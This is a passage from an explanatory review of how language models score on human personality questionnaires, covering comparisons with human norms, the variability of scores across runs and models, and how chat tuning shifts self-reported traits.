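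Psychologists disagree about why the traits correlate, and this affects what the percentages mean. Replication Index's *When personality psychologists are high* (2019) recounts part of the dispute. In 2002, DeYoung, Peterson and Higgins proposed that serotonin is related to "stability", a combination of high agreeableness and conscientiousness with low neuroticism. In 2006, DeYoung used several measurement methods to separate personality from the effects of the method, and found strong evidence that a general evaluative bias, the tendency of some people to describe themselves favourably on everything, contributes to the correlations.

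If so, the table shows how many people would describe themselves this way, and fewer would actually be this way. Removing the bias would lower the correlations. If they were 0.1, for example, only about 1 person in 440 would have a higher average.

### Applying the calculation to the models

The respondent in this example has more uniform scores than any of the models. In PsychoBench, the models were closest to people on openness and extraversion, which lowers their averages. The next table applies a mean correlation of 0.25 to z-scores calculated from Huang and colleagues' results. The percentages are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

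| Respondent (BFI-44) | Average score, 1 to 5, with neuroticism reversed | Average z-score | People who would score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sample | 3.38 | 0 | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.76 | 0.50 | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.06 | 0.90 | 8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.24 | 1.14 | 4% |
| GPT-4 | 4.32 | 1.26 | 2% |
| text-davinci-003 | 4.56 | 1.57 | 0.6% |

Only text-davinci-003 is as extreme as the imaginary respondent. The seven models that Bodroža and colleagues tested on the BFI-2 are much less extreme. About 18 percent of people would score above GPT-4o, which has the highest average of the seven, and about 44 percent would score above Gemini. The models were told to pretend to be human, which may have made them look more ordinary than they are by default.

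Other definitions of an unusual combination give very different answers. A strict one counts only people who score at least 1.5 SDs above the mean on every trait, so a very high score on one trait cannot make up for a lower score on another. About 1 person in 750,000 would meet this standard if the traits were uncorrelated, and about 1 in 3,700 if every pair correlated at 0.25. None of the models in PsychoBench would meet it, because they all score too low on extraversion.

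A looser definition of unusual is being far from the average person in any direction. Statisticians measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for the correlations between traits. With correlations of 0.25, about 34 percent of people are at least as far from the average as someone who scores 1.5 SDs above it on all five traits. People can be this unusual in many ways, such as being anxious and outgoing or organised and cold, and most of these combinations are undesirable. The respondent's distance from the average is unremarkable, but the profile is rare because every difference is in the desirable direction.

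All of these figures assume normal distributions, so they become less reliable towards the extremes.

### Perfect scores and Personality Bench

A respondent who gives the most agreeable possible answer to every item scores 5.00, the highest possible score. Because of this ceiling effect, a considerate neighbour and someone who has spent a lifetime caring for strangers might both score 5.00, although a test with more demanding statements could separate them. The z-score for a perfect score is therefore a minimum estimate of how far the respondent is from the human average.

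The BFI-44's ceiling also limits how rare a whole profile can look, however extreme the respondent's behaviour. Perfect scores on all five traits give an average z-score of 2.12 against the PsychoBench human sample. With correlations of 0.25 between traits, that average is 3.35 SDs above the mean, or about 1 person in 2,500, which is the rarest result this calculation can give.

EarthPilot's *If LLMs are all persona, whose persona are they?* reports results from Personality Bench, a June 2026 data set covering 31 models from seven developers on 13 questionnaires, including the IPIP-50. The researchers collected 129,720 answers, averaging 30 per request. They tested seven successive releases of Claude five times each. Agreeableness fell from a perfect 5.00 in the first release to 4.42 in the sixth, then rose to 4.64 in the seventh, Claude Fable 5.

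EarthPilot concludes that there is no lasting "Claude personality" and that developers in effect create the assistant's character anew with each release. The evidence for this is thin. If the scores come from the ten agreeableness items of the IPIP-50, a fall of 0.58 points is equivalent to about six answers moving from 5 to 4, and five runs give only a rough idea of how much one release varies by chance. The true decline could also be larger than the measured one, because the release that scored 5.00, the maximum, might have scored higher on a longer scale.

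These scores change across releases, but even the lowest is above the human average. On the Open Psychometrics norm for the IPIP-50, a score of 4.42 is at about the 81st percentile and 4.64 is at about the 88th.

The EarthPilot pages also give each model a short character sketch, which a reader could easily mistake for a comparison with people. The sketch of Claude Opus 4.8 describes it as "very high on Neuroticism", but only relative to the other models in the data set. A model could be among the most neurotic of the 31 and still be calmer than most people.

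### Models' answers for a typical human

The researchers gave each model the questionnaires twice, once to answer as itself and once as a typical human. Every leading model rated the typical human as markedly more neurotic than itself, and less open, less agreeable and less conscientious. The gap for neuroticism was 1.69 points on the five-point scale, or about two human SDs on the Open Psychometrics norm.

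This gap compares the models' descriptions of themselves with their own estimate of a typical human, so it does not measure how far the models are from real people. If the models had placed the typical human exactly at the Open Psychometrics average of 3.07, their own average would have to be 1.38, which is lower than any neuroticism score in PsychoBench. They may have described themselves as that calm, or they may have overestimated how anxious people are. Comparing both sets of answers with a human sample would show which.

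The result does show that the models can give two different profiles on request, so their usual answers are not simply their best guess at how an average person would respond.

### The ideal personality

Okada and colleagues provide a way to compare the profile with what people admire. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each of 100 IPIP statements is in an adult, from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable), thirty times each. To check these ratings against human opinion, they had both models rate 100 adjectives that people had rated in an earlier study, and each model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.95. The models therefore rank traits much as people do, although people might use the extremes of the scale less often.

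The researchers list ratings for 60 of the statements, twelve per trait. Reversing the ratings of statements that describe the less desirable end, and then averaging by trait, gives the following figures:

| Trait | Average desirability (5 is neutral) | Examples, with original ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 8.3 | "Complete tasks successfully" (9.00), "Shirk my duties" (1.03) |
| Emotional stability | 8.2 | "Remain calm under pressure" (9.00), "Often feel blue" (1.63) |
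| Agreeableness | 8.1 | "Respect others" (9.00), "Contradict others" (3.23) |
| Openness | 7.3 | "Enjoy hearing new ideas" (8.75), "Do not like poetry" (4.63) |
| Extraversion | 7.2 | "Make friends easily" (8.07), "Don't talk a lot" (4.98) |

The order roughly matches the size of the gaps that Shao and colleagues found between models and people. Being quiet is rated close to neutral, and being the life of the party is rated only 6.47. A respondent could therefore come close to the ideal while being only moderately outgoing, which is how most of the models score on self-report.

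This comparison is rough. It covers five traits, and Okada and colleagues chose the 60 statements so that they could be paired by desirability, which means the statements may not be typical of each trait.

The changes people want to make to their own personalities suggest a partly different ideal. *Goals to change personality traits* (Hudson and Roberts, 2014) found in four studies that the vast majority of people want to change some aspect of their personality. The health website Good Medicine (2015) reports that more than 87 percent of participants in these studies wanted to become more extraverted and over 97 percent wanted to become more conscientious. According to Hudson (2018), about 85 to 95 percent of participants across several such studies wanted to move towards the desirable end of each trait.

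Most of that research used college-aged samples, but older adults have the same wish. *Do People's Desires to Change Their Personality Traits Vary With Age?* surveyed 6,800 adults aged 18 to 70 and found that at least 78 percent of people at any age wanted to increase on each trait, though older adults wanted slightly smaller increases.

These wishes point in the same direction as the models' profile, except that people also want to be more extraverted, and the models describe themselves as only slightly more extraverted than the average person. The wording of the question also matters, because almost anyone will agree with a statement such as "I want to be helpful and unselfish with others". The University of Arizona's *Want to Change Your Personality?* describes a study in which participants who wanted to change wrote in their own words what they would change. Most people in that study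 wanted more extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and the summary does not list agreeableness or openness among the common wishes.

In a study of about 800 participants, Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin similarly found that people were less interested in improving their honesty, compassion and fairness than in improving traits unrelated to morality, according to the British Psychological Society. People may see kindness as less important for themselves, or they may think they are already kind enough. Either way, people more readily rate very high agreeableness as admirable than try to acquire it.

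The Big Five has no separate trait for narcissism, so high Big Five scores can also make a model look closer to the ideal than it is. In Personality Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.29 for narcissism, which few people would consider ideal, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 2.00.

### Similar shape, different level

Researchers often measure how alike two profiles are by correlating them across traits. An average person's profile resembles the ideal one, so a high correlation between a model's profile and the ideal does not by itself show that the model describes an ideal person. Edwards observed in 1953 that the more desirable people consider a trait, the higher they tend to score on it. Psychologists call the resulting problem the normativeness-desirability confound, and Wood and Furr analysed it in 2016. A profile's resemblance to either the average or the ideal can be a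 by-product of its resemblance to the other.

*A More Complete Picture of Personality* (Borkenau and Leising, 2016) gives the example of an imaginary man called Tim, who scores 5 for lazy, 7 for self-assured and 7 for friendly on a scale from 0 to 9. The average person in the example scores 3, 6 and 8. Subtracting these from Tim's scores leaves +2, +1 and −1, which Borkenau and Leising call his distinctive profile. He is lazier and more self-assured than average but less friendly, although his raw scores suggest a friendly man with a lazy streak. Z-scores based on human norms similarly show how the models differ from the average person.

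The correlation by itself gives little information, as the BFI scores in the previous section show. If the ideal is a perfect score on every trait, with 1 for neuroticism and 5 for the rest, the average person's profile in Bodroža and colleagues' human sample correlates 0.65 with it. Llama 3's BFI-2 profile correlates 0.91 and GPT-4's BFI-44 profile 0.92, so by this measure the two models are almost equally close to the ideal.

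The three models' average scores are very different. With neuroticism reversed, Llama 3 averages 3.83 and its human comparison group 3.44, which puts Llama 3 about a quarter of the way from the average person to a perfect 5. GPT-4 is 58 percent of the way there, and text-davinci-003 is 73 percent. The correlation with the ideal profile also depends on an arbitrary scoring choice. If emotional stability is scored instead of neuroticism, the ideal profile is a 5 on all five traits, and the correlation is undefined because those scores don't vary.

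The average level, or elevation, is therefore more informative than the shape. It also helps to explain why models from different developers look alike. Borkenau and Leising point out that there are far fewer ways to be ideal than to fall short, so profiles become more similar as they approach the ideal. They cite a study in which people described those they liked in favourable and similar terms, but gave more neutral and varied descriptions of those they disliked. Two models can give similar answers because both describe themselves favourably, even if they have nothing more specific in common.

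Subtracting the average profile does not remove this favourable tendency, since a respondent who exaggerates every virtue will still be above average on everything. *Similarity and Positivity of Personality Profiles Consistently Predict Relationship Satisfaction in Dyads* instead treats similarity and positivity as separate predictors. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* explains why they should be separated when people judge others. A judge can match the average profile either by knowing what people are generally like or by describing everyone favourably. Either could also explain why a model's answers resemble the average person's.

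## Why do models' scores vary so much less than people's?

In PsychoBench, GPT-3.5 Turbo's ten agreeableness scores had an SD of 0.2, while the human sample had an SD of 0.7. These SDs aren't directly comparable, because the model's measures variation across repeated runs of one model, while the human sample's measures differences between people.

Papers on this subject use "variability" for three kinds of spread. Run-to-run spread is how much one model's scores vary when researchers repeat the questionnaire. Between-model spread is how much scores vary from one model to another. Persona spread is how much one model's answers vary when researchers prompt it to answer as different people.

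### Retaking a test and comparing respondents

A person's score on one occasion has three parts:

score = average of all people + the person's lasting difference from that average + a change on that occasion

If the lasting differences and the occasional changes are unrelated, their variances add up:

variance of a human sample = variance between persons + variance within a person

When people take a test twice, the correlation between their two scores equals the share of the variance that comes from differences between people. For Big Five scales this correlation is typically about 0.8, so about 0.2 of the variance comes from changes within a person. In a sample with an SD of 0.7, one person's repeated scores would therefore have an SD of about 0.7 × √0.2 = 0.31.

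Repeated runs of a model all come from the same respondent, so their scores show only how much that respondent varies from one occasion to the next. They should be compared with the human figure for that variation, 0.31, rather than the SD of 0.7 across people. Because each model is a separate respondent, the spread between models can be compared with the SD across people. The table shows both comparisons for the five models in PsychoBench, using the BFI-44 means and SDs published by Huang and colleagues.

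| Trait | SD between people | Expected SD of one person's repeated scores | Average SD of one model's runs | SD between the five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Neuroticism | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Openness | 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Extraversion | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

On average, a model's score varied from run to run about as much as a person's would, but scores varied less between models than between people. The standard deviation between models was about 63 percent of the human one for agreeableness and neuroticism, and 23 percent for extraversion. The same calculation for the seven models that Bodroža and colleagues tested on the BFI-2 gives 50 percent for agreeableness and 29 percent for neuroticism.

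Five or seven models are too few for a precise estimate of how much models vary. Without Llama 2 7B, the least agreeable model in PsychoBench, the SD for agreeableness would fall from 0.44 to 0.22.

### One model, many runs

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, had GPT-4 take the 60-item BFI-2 100 times at temperature 1. They kept the items in their published order and left each earlier question and answer in the prompt. GPT-4 gave the same answer all 100 times on 18 items. They recorded refusals as "neutral", so an item that GPT-4 always refused would also count as one that never varied.

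The researchers then looked for the Big Five in the items that did vary. Among 470 people, the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading of 0.60 on openness. A loading is the correlation between an item and a trait, and its square is the share of the item's variance that the trait explains, here 36 percent. In GPT-4's answers the loading was 0.25, so openness explained only about 6 percent of the variance. The researchers conclude that the questionnaire does not measure the same thing in GPT-4 as in people.

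This result only weakly supports that conclusion. All 100 sets of answers came from one model with nearly the same prompt, so the differences between them are mostly retest noise. Psychologists found the Big Five in differences between people, and 100 sittings by one person might not reveal five traits either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is open to dispute. Their earlier paper, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), provides better evidence, because they created variety by assigning personas or setting the first answer at random, and the human pattern still did not appear.

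*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, AAAI 2026) seems to contradict the finding that answers barely vary. The researchers gave open models of many sizes the BFI-44 and a questionnaire on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They tested 250 random question orders and, separately, 100 paraphrases of each question. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters (the internal numbers a model learns in training), answers to the same question had an SD above 0.3.

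Both findings can be true because the researchers varied different things. Sühr and colleagues kept the wording and order fixed and let the model pick its answers at random from its own probabilities. Tosato and colleagues ran most of their tests at temperature zero, which removes nearly all of that randomness, and changed the prompt instead. The variance of a model's answers is the sum of the two sources:

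total variance = average variance with the prompt held fixed + variance between the averages for different prompts

A model can therefore give almost the same answer every time to one prompt and a different, equally consistent answer to another.

An SD of 0.3 is also smaller than "persistent instability" suggests. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has an SD of 0.3. The BFI-44 has nine agreeableness items, and if nine such answers varied independently, their average would have an SD of 0.1. The trait score would vary more if a new question order pushed all nine answers in the same direction.

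Smaller models varied more than larger ones. Keeping earlier questions in the conversation increased the variation in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters but reduced it in the four larger ones. Asking models to write out their reasoning before answering generally increased the variation, although many of them then assigned higher probabilities to the answers they gave. The researchers suggest that the variation increased because the models wrote different justifications each time, which led to different answers.

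Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of several parts of a prompt at once in *The Unsampled Truth*. They gave the BFI to 13 small models (up to 14 billion parameters) and wrote five equivalent versions each of the persona description, the instruction, the item and the answer symbols (such as 1 to 5 or A to E). They read off the probability of each option instead of sampling answers. Switching between two equivalent prompts shifted these probabilities by an average of 0.5 to 1.05 scale points, depending on the model. Instructions and answer symbols generally mattered more than wording, which is awkward for personality research because answer symbols have nothing to do with personality.

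Some, but not all, large recent models may be less sensitive to prompt wording. When Shao and colleagues reworded their prompt without changing its meaning, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini changed their answers relatively little. Other models changed more, and some changed more in one language than in the other. On the IPIP-50, the new wording mainly affected which questions the models declined to answer.

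### Differences between models

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) first checked the content validity of five Big Five inventories, meaning whether the items suitably describe the trait for the respondents being tested. Items written for people were not adequate, but items adapted for language models could be. The researchers then gave the inventory that did best to 244 models from 49 model families. Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the total variance in scores.

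A percentage like this depends on what else is in the total. In the PsychoBench results, for example, differences between traits account for about 77 percent of the variance in the five models' scores, mainly because all five score low on neuroticism and higher on everything else. Differences between models account for 12 percent and differences between repeated runs for 11 percent. In the human sample, differences between traits account for 9 percent and differences between people for 91 percent.

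Scoring emotional stability instead of neuroticism raises the models' share from 12 to 39 percent and lowers the people's share from 91 to 78 percent, even though the answers are the same. The models' share is smaller with either scoring. But the 3 percent does not mean that models differ from one another 3 percent as much as people do.

Differences between models can also be reliable even when they account for a small share of the variance. Suppose that 3 percent of the variance in single answers came from lasting differences between models, and that the rest varied independently from answer to answer. An average over 12 answers, the number of items per trait in the BFI-2, would then correlate only 0.27 with an average over 12 other answers. With 300 answers in each average, the correlation would be 0.90, so a very long questionnaire would rank the models well even though a short one would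 rank them poorly.

Zierahn and colleagues' other main result is that four of the Big Five traits were so closely related across models, with correlations of at least 0.92, that they merged into one. Two traits that correlate at 0.92 share about 85 percent of their variance, so these models' scores on the four traits are nearly the same measurement repeated. In people, the average correlation between Big Five traits is only about 0.2 to 0.3, so knowing that someone is agreeable tells you little about how organised they are.

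Two people with the same agreeableness score can still differ in many combinations of the other traits, but models have far fewer ways to differ because four of the traits merge into one dimension. That dimension could be a general tendency to give favourable answers or another response bias. Meyer and colleagues found that response bias dominates the differences between models on the IPIP-NEO-300.

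Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found a similar pattern across a much wider range of tests. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from anxiety to religion, including the BFI-2. A single dimension accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance in the models' questionnaire scores, and the next largest accounted for 12.0 percent. This first dimension partly reflects how readily a model agrees with statements about feelings and inner experience, and partly how socially desirable its answers are.

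Scores on this dimension ranged from −10.34 to 8.05, and models from the same developer could be far apart. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, while GPT-5.4 Pro had the lowest score, −10.34. Models therefore do differ, but a Big Five profile may describe those differences poorly.

The models agreed with each other more when the researchers asked them to answer as a typical human than when they answered for themselves. The variance between models on a typical item fell by about 61 percent (a 37 percent fall in the SD). The models largely agreed on how well the BFI-2 item "Is compassionate, has a soft heart" describes a typical human, but their answers for themselves had about 13 times the variance.

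Questionnaires built for models pick up more dependable differences between models. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) describes two dimensions, one covering warmth and a sense of meaning and the other covering distress, loss of control and personal flaws. Across 41 models, scores on the same items eight months apart correlated at 0.93. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* identifies five dimensions on which repeated runs correlated at 0.965 or higher. None of these five had a statistically reliable correlation with any BFI-44 trait.

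The number of models in a study is a poor measure of how varied they are. Sühr and colleagues point out that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of which descend from very few pretrained ones. Human norms have a similar problem, since volunteers are not a random sample. But researchers could draw a random sample of people, while nobody has defined the population of models to sample from.

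### One model answering as many people

Frising and Balcells used persona prompts based on fictional characters to obtain Big Five scores across the human range. But characters like Tony Soprano are more extreme than most people, and reproducing the differences between ordinary people would be a harder test for a model.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, examined this in four public data sets where models answered questions on behalf of real participants. The questions came from surveys and social science experiments, not Big Five inventories, so the results apply to personality scores only by analogy. In most of the data, the prompts described each participant by details such as demographics, psychological measures and earlier survey answers.

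In three of the four data sets, the models' answers varied much less than the participants'. The models' median standard deviation per item was 0.63 times the human one in the Megastudy, a collection of 18 studies, 0.58 times in the Twin-2K-500 survey, and 0.49 times in a set of 210 social science experiments. It was 0.99 times the human one in a survey of American voters, but that analysis covered only four political attitude questions and used the much older GPT-3.

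Some of this narrowing is expected because people's answers contain noise. Twin-2K-500 asked the same participants the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. After removing each question's average answer, 61.2 percent of the variance was stable and 38.8 percent was noise. A simulation that captured all the stable differences and none of the noise would have an SD √0.612 = 0.78 times the human SD. The actual ratio was only 0.58, so missing noise cannot explain all of the narrowing.

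People's answers to a single question correlated at 0.61 across the two occasions. In the study of 50 models, which answered as themselves, three items appeared twice with identical prompts. The answers to these items correlated at 0.55 across models, and 70.5 percent matched exactly. Single answers thus distinguish models about as reliably as they distinguish people, though the comparison is loose because it rests on only three repeated items and the people answered different questions.

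Even the spread that persona prompts do produce has little to do with the people they describe. The models' predictions explained between 1.8 and 10.8 percent of the variance in how participants differed from the average answer. In Twin-2K-500 the figure was 5.3 percent. At that accuracy, predictions that minimised error would stay close to the average, with an SD only about √0.053 = 0.23 times the human SD. The SD of the model's answers was more than twice that, which was still too small to imitate a population but larger than the model's accuracy justified.

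In all four data sets, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model. But the personas had some effect. When Ahn and colleagues assigned each participant's predictions to someone else in the Megastudy, the variance explained dropped from 4.4 percent to almost nothing.

Further training on human answers widened the spread without making the simulated people more accurate. In the Megastudy, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on participants' earlier answers had 93 percent of the human standard deviation, up from 63 percent. But it captured less of how particular people responded to particular questions, and that share of the variance fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percent. So a human-sized standard deviation is poor evidence that a model has reproduced real differences between people.

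### What narrows the answers

The most direct cause of low run-to-run spread is that models often give one answer most of the probability. If a model gives one option a probability of 99 percent, ten runs will usually produce ten identical answers. For an item to have an even chance of getting the same answer 100 times in a row, that answer needs a probability of about 99.3 percent on each run. GPT-4 must have given one answer at least roughly this probability on many of the 18 items that never varied. Further training tends to concentrate probability on fewer answers, and *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models' Big Five scores had SDs 15 to 33 percent lower than those of untuned versions.

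Shared training aims are a more plausible explanation for why different models give similar answers than sharp probabilities, since each model could put most of its probability on a different answer. Developers want assistants that are helpful, patient and dependable, and they train on overlapping collections of text, so their models learn similar self-descriptions. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, and models from the same developer can still have different profiles, as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro do.

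Models that tend to pick the same point on the scale for every item can also get similar scores, even if each model prefers a different point. On a questionnaire with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, a respondent who always answers 2 and one who always answers 5 both score exactly 3.0. On the ten agreeableness items of the IPIP-50, which are not quite balanced, they would score 2.8 and 3.4, a difference of 0.6 even though their answers differ by three points.

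Some models give the same answer to all 300 items, and Meyer and colleagues excluded them from one of their analyses. But a fixed answer leads to scores near the middle of the scale, so it cannot be why so many models describe themselves as very agreeable and calm.

The remaining possible explanation is a ceiling effect, since scores close to the maximum of 5 have little room to vary between runs or between models. Tosato and colleagues found that larger models had more extreme scores and more consistent answers, and they suggest that the ceiling may have produced some of the apparent consistency.

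The PsychoBench figures suggest that ceiling effects explain only part of the low variation. Relative to people, the five models differ least from one another on extraversion, yet they average 3.7 on that trait, well away from either end of the scale. The BFI-2 results support this, because the seven models average 2.7 on neuroticism and still have less than a third of the human SD. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) also reports no ceiling effects in ordinary Big Five self-reports. When its prompts assigned personas, however, 48 percent of the openness results were at the top of the scale.

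### Is a narrow spread evidence of a stable character?

Almost any model, whatever its training, gives nearly identical answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, so an SD of about zero results from how the researchers ran the test. A small SD at higher temperatures is more informative, but it still shows only that the model responds consistently to one prompt.

An average can also vary less than the answers it is calculated from. In the study by Bodroža and colleagues, GPT-4's neuroticism score had a standard deviation of 0.00, even though its answers to the individual items were inconsistent.

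Psychologists call a trait stable when people who score higher than others still do so months later, in new situations and on different measures of the trait. Some models meet the first condition, as the correlation of 0.93 over eight months shows. That correlation is between models' rankings on two dimensions designed for them, and it does not establish that their Big Five profiles are equally lasting. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers to personality tests with six defining characteristics of personality and found that the answers fully met none of them.

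Consistency between items is not conclusive either, because models may recognise a familiar questionnaire. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), models gave similar scores to items about the same trait or value when the items came from established questionnaires. Scores calculated from the probabilities of generated text did not show this pattern.

In a more demanding check, the study of 25 models used a questionnaire that measured the same intended characteristics with both direct statements about the model and short scenarios. If each model had a stable character that both formats measured, the models that scored high on one should have scored high on the other. Instead, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.07, even though the models' scores were almost perfectly repeatable from run to run.

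## What does chat tuning change?

A base model learns to continue text by many writers, some kind, some anxious and some cruel, so it isn't obvious why an assistant built from it should describe itself as kind and calm. The profile may come from the pretraining text or from later training. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by asking a base model and its chat-tuned version the same questions.

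### Can a base model answer a questionnaire?

Base models' personality scores are often not meaningful, which makes it hard to compare them with those of chat-tuned models. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) tested 18 models, including six pairs of base and tuned versions of the same size. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025). Each model took the IPIP-NEO-300 and the BFI 1,250 times, once for each combination of 50 short biographies (one described an animal shelter worker who likes mushroom ravioli), five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale.

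If both questionnaires measure the same traits, a prompt that produces a high agreeableness score on one should also produce a high score on the other. This held for most of the tuned models. For the three sizes of Llama 2-Chat, the correlations between the two questionnaires averaged 0.59, 0.82 and 0.80 across the five traits, compared with −0.01, −0.01 and 0.00 for the base versions. The tuned model had the higher correlation on all five traits in each of the six pairs of base and tuned models, although Mistral 7B Instruct averaged only 0.28.

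Google's base model PaLM 62B also gave inconsistent answers within a single questionnaire. Psychologists measure this consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when answers to items about the same trait agree and can turn negative when they conflict. PaLM's values ranged from −0.55 to 0.67, while those of its tuned version, Flan-PaLM 62B, were mostly in the mid to high 0.90s.

A base model's average score may still be meaningful when its correlations are near zero. The correlations depend on how scores change from prompt to prompt, so a model that ignored the biographies and called itself agreeable every time would also have correlations near zero. Low consistency within a questionnaire is stronger evidence that a score is meaningless. A model that picks answers by their number or position, whatever the item says, will score near the middle of a balanced scale. A tuned version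 that responds to the items' content will then seem to have acquired a personality, even though part of the change comes from learning to answer questions.

### Self-descriptions before and after tuning

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six small base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families and had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. Every model answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

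The researchers report that tuned models were about 1.5 SDs higher in openness, half an SD higher in agreeableness and 1 SD lower in neuroticism than base models. These figures come from a logistic regression that used standardised trait scores to predict whether a set of answers came from a base or a tuned model, so they are not really gaps between scores. Because the regression contained no human data, one SD is the spread of the models' own scores, not of human scores.

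The coefficient for openness was 1.48, so a score one SD higher, with the other traits unchanged, multiplies the odds that the answers came from a tuned model by e^1.48, or about 4.4. One SD more agreeableness (coefficient 0.74) roughly doubles the odds, and one SD more neuroticism (−1.20) cuts them by about 70 percent.

A coefficient can be converted into a gap only in simple cases. With one trait, equal numbers of base and tuned results, and normal distributions with the same spread,

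coefficient = gap / (1 − gap² / 4)

where the gap is measured in SDs of all the scores together. A coefficient of 1.48 would then correspond to a gap of 1.06 SDs, 0.74 to a gap of 0.66, and −1.20 to a gap of −0.94. Han and colleagues' regression contains six correlated traits, so even this conversion is only a rough guide. Each coefficient shows what one trait adds once the regression has taken the other five into account. The negative coefficient for conscientiousness (−0.61, not statistically significant) therefore doesn't mean that tuning made the models describe themselves as less organised.

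The directions of the changes are more trustworthy than their sizes, though the result for agreeableness is fragile. Its 95 percent confidence interval starts at 0.03, barely above zero, and the many repeated runs come from only six pairs.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* reports the change in points on the answer scale. The researchers scored both versions in each of four pairs by the probability of each numbered answer. They averaged the results over both orders of the answer options to reduce the effect of a preference for one position. Scores for agreeableness and for two values, benevolence and universalism, rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.88 points on average. On the BFI-44, a rise of that size would be about 1.3 human SDs in the PsychoBench sample, but the average also includes the two values, which come from a different questionnaire.

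Zierahn and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions within their set of 244 models and found that tuning shifted Big Five scores towards socially desirable traits. Four of the five traits nearly merged into one across their models, so the apparently separate improvements may be a single change in how favourably a model describes itself.

Tuning also seems to make models worse at predicting what people say. According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, Binz and colleagues measured how much probability models gave to the answers that study participants actually chose. Base models did better than their tuned versions in the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families, at every size. This is compatible with the findings of Serapio-García and colleagues because the two studies tested different abilities. A tuned model can answer consistently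 as one imagined respondent and still be worse at estimating how real people's answers are distributed.

### Scenario questions give a different result

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, tested models with questions about everyday situations instead of asking them to describe themselves. Their test, TRAIT, has 8,000 multiple-choice questions covering the Big Five, narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They created it by expanding 71 items from two human questionnaires, using GPT-4 and a large database of everyday situations. Each question has two options typical of someone high on the trait and two typical of someone low on it. A model's score is the percentage of questions on which it chooses a "high" option. In a sample of 200 items, two psychology professionals identified the intended level of the options with 97.5 percent accuracy.

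The researchers report that, on average, tuning raised agreeableness by 12.9 points and conscientiousness by 14.9, and lowered extraversion by 14.8, openness by 7.7 and neuroticism by 4.5. Individual models varied widely. The table compares five base models with tuned versions from the same developers, using the paper's detailed scores averaged over three prompt wordings. In the Mistral and Gemma pairs, the base and tuned models come from slightly different releases.

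| Model | Agreeableness | Openness | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +23.0 | −8.8 | −7.9 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | +5.1 | −17.2 | −13.8 | +14.1 |
| Mistral 7B | −1.4 | −21.3 | −9.6 | +17.4 |
| OLMo 7B | +11.0 | +5.4 | −11.6 | −7.0 |
| Gemma 2B | +12.0 | +3.9 | −12.9 | +3.1 |

Extraversion fell in all five pairs and agreeableness rose in four. Conscientiousness, which is not in the table, barely changed in Mistral and rose by 2 to 27 points in the others. Neuroticism rose in four pairs, so the average fall of 4.5 points does not describe these models. The researchers may have averaged a different selection of models.

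This conflicts with Han and colleagues' results, especially on openness. They found that higher openness was the strongest sign of a tuned model, whereas TRAIT shows large falls in openness for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Both studies include these two models, so a different choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement.

The type of question is a more likely cause. In one TRAIT question, someone who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walks social instead of peaceful, and asks what to do. Recommending solo walks counts as low extraversion, but it is also sensible advice for someone who wants peace. A tuned model that responds more to what the user wants would choose that answer more often, and could still rate itself as outgoing on the BFI. The same may be true of openness if the "low" options are often the practical ones. TRAIT scores would then partly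 measure what a model advises others to do.

TRAIT also suggests that some of the profile was there before tuning. A model that chose at random would score about 50 on every trait. The five base models scored between 53 and 74 on agreeableness, at least 60 on conscientiousness and between 18 and 40 on neuroticism, which means they chose the calmer options on most neuroticism questions. This is evidence against the idea that tuning turns a neutral model into a calm one. The scores don't show how the base models compare with people, because TRAIT has no human norm and people might also choose the calm options most of the time.

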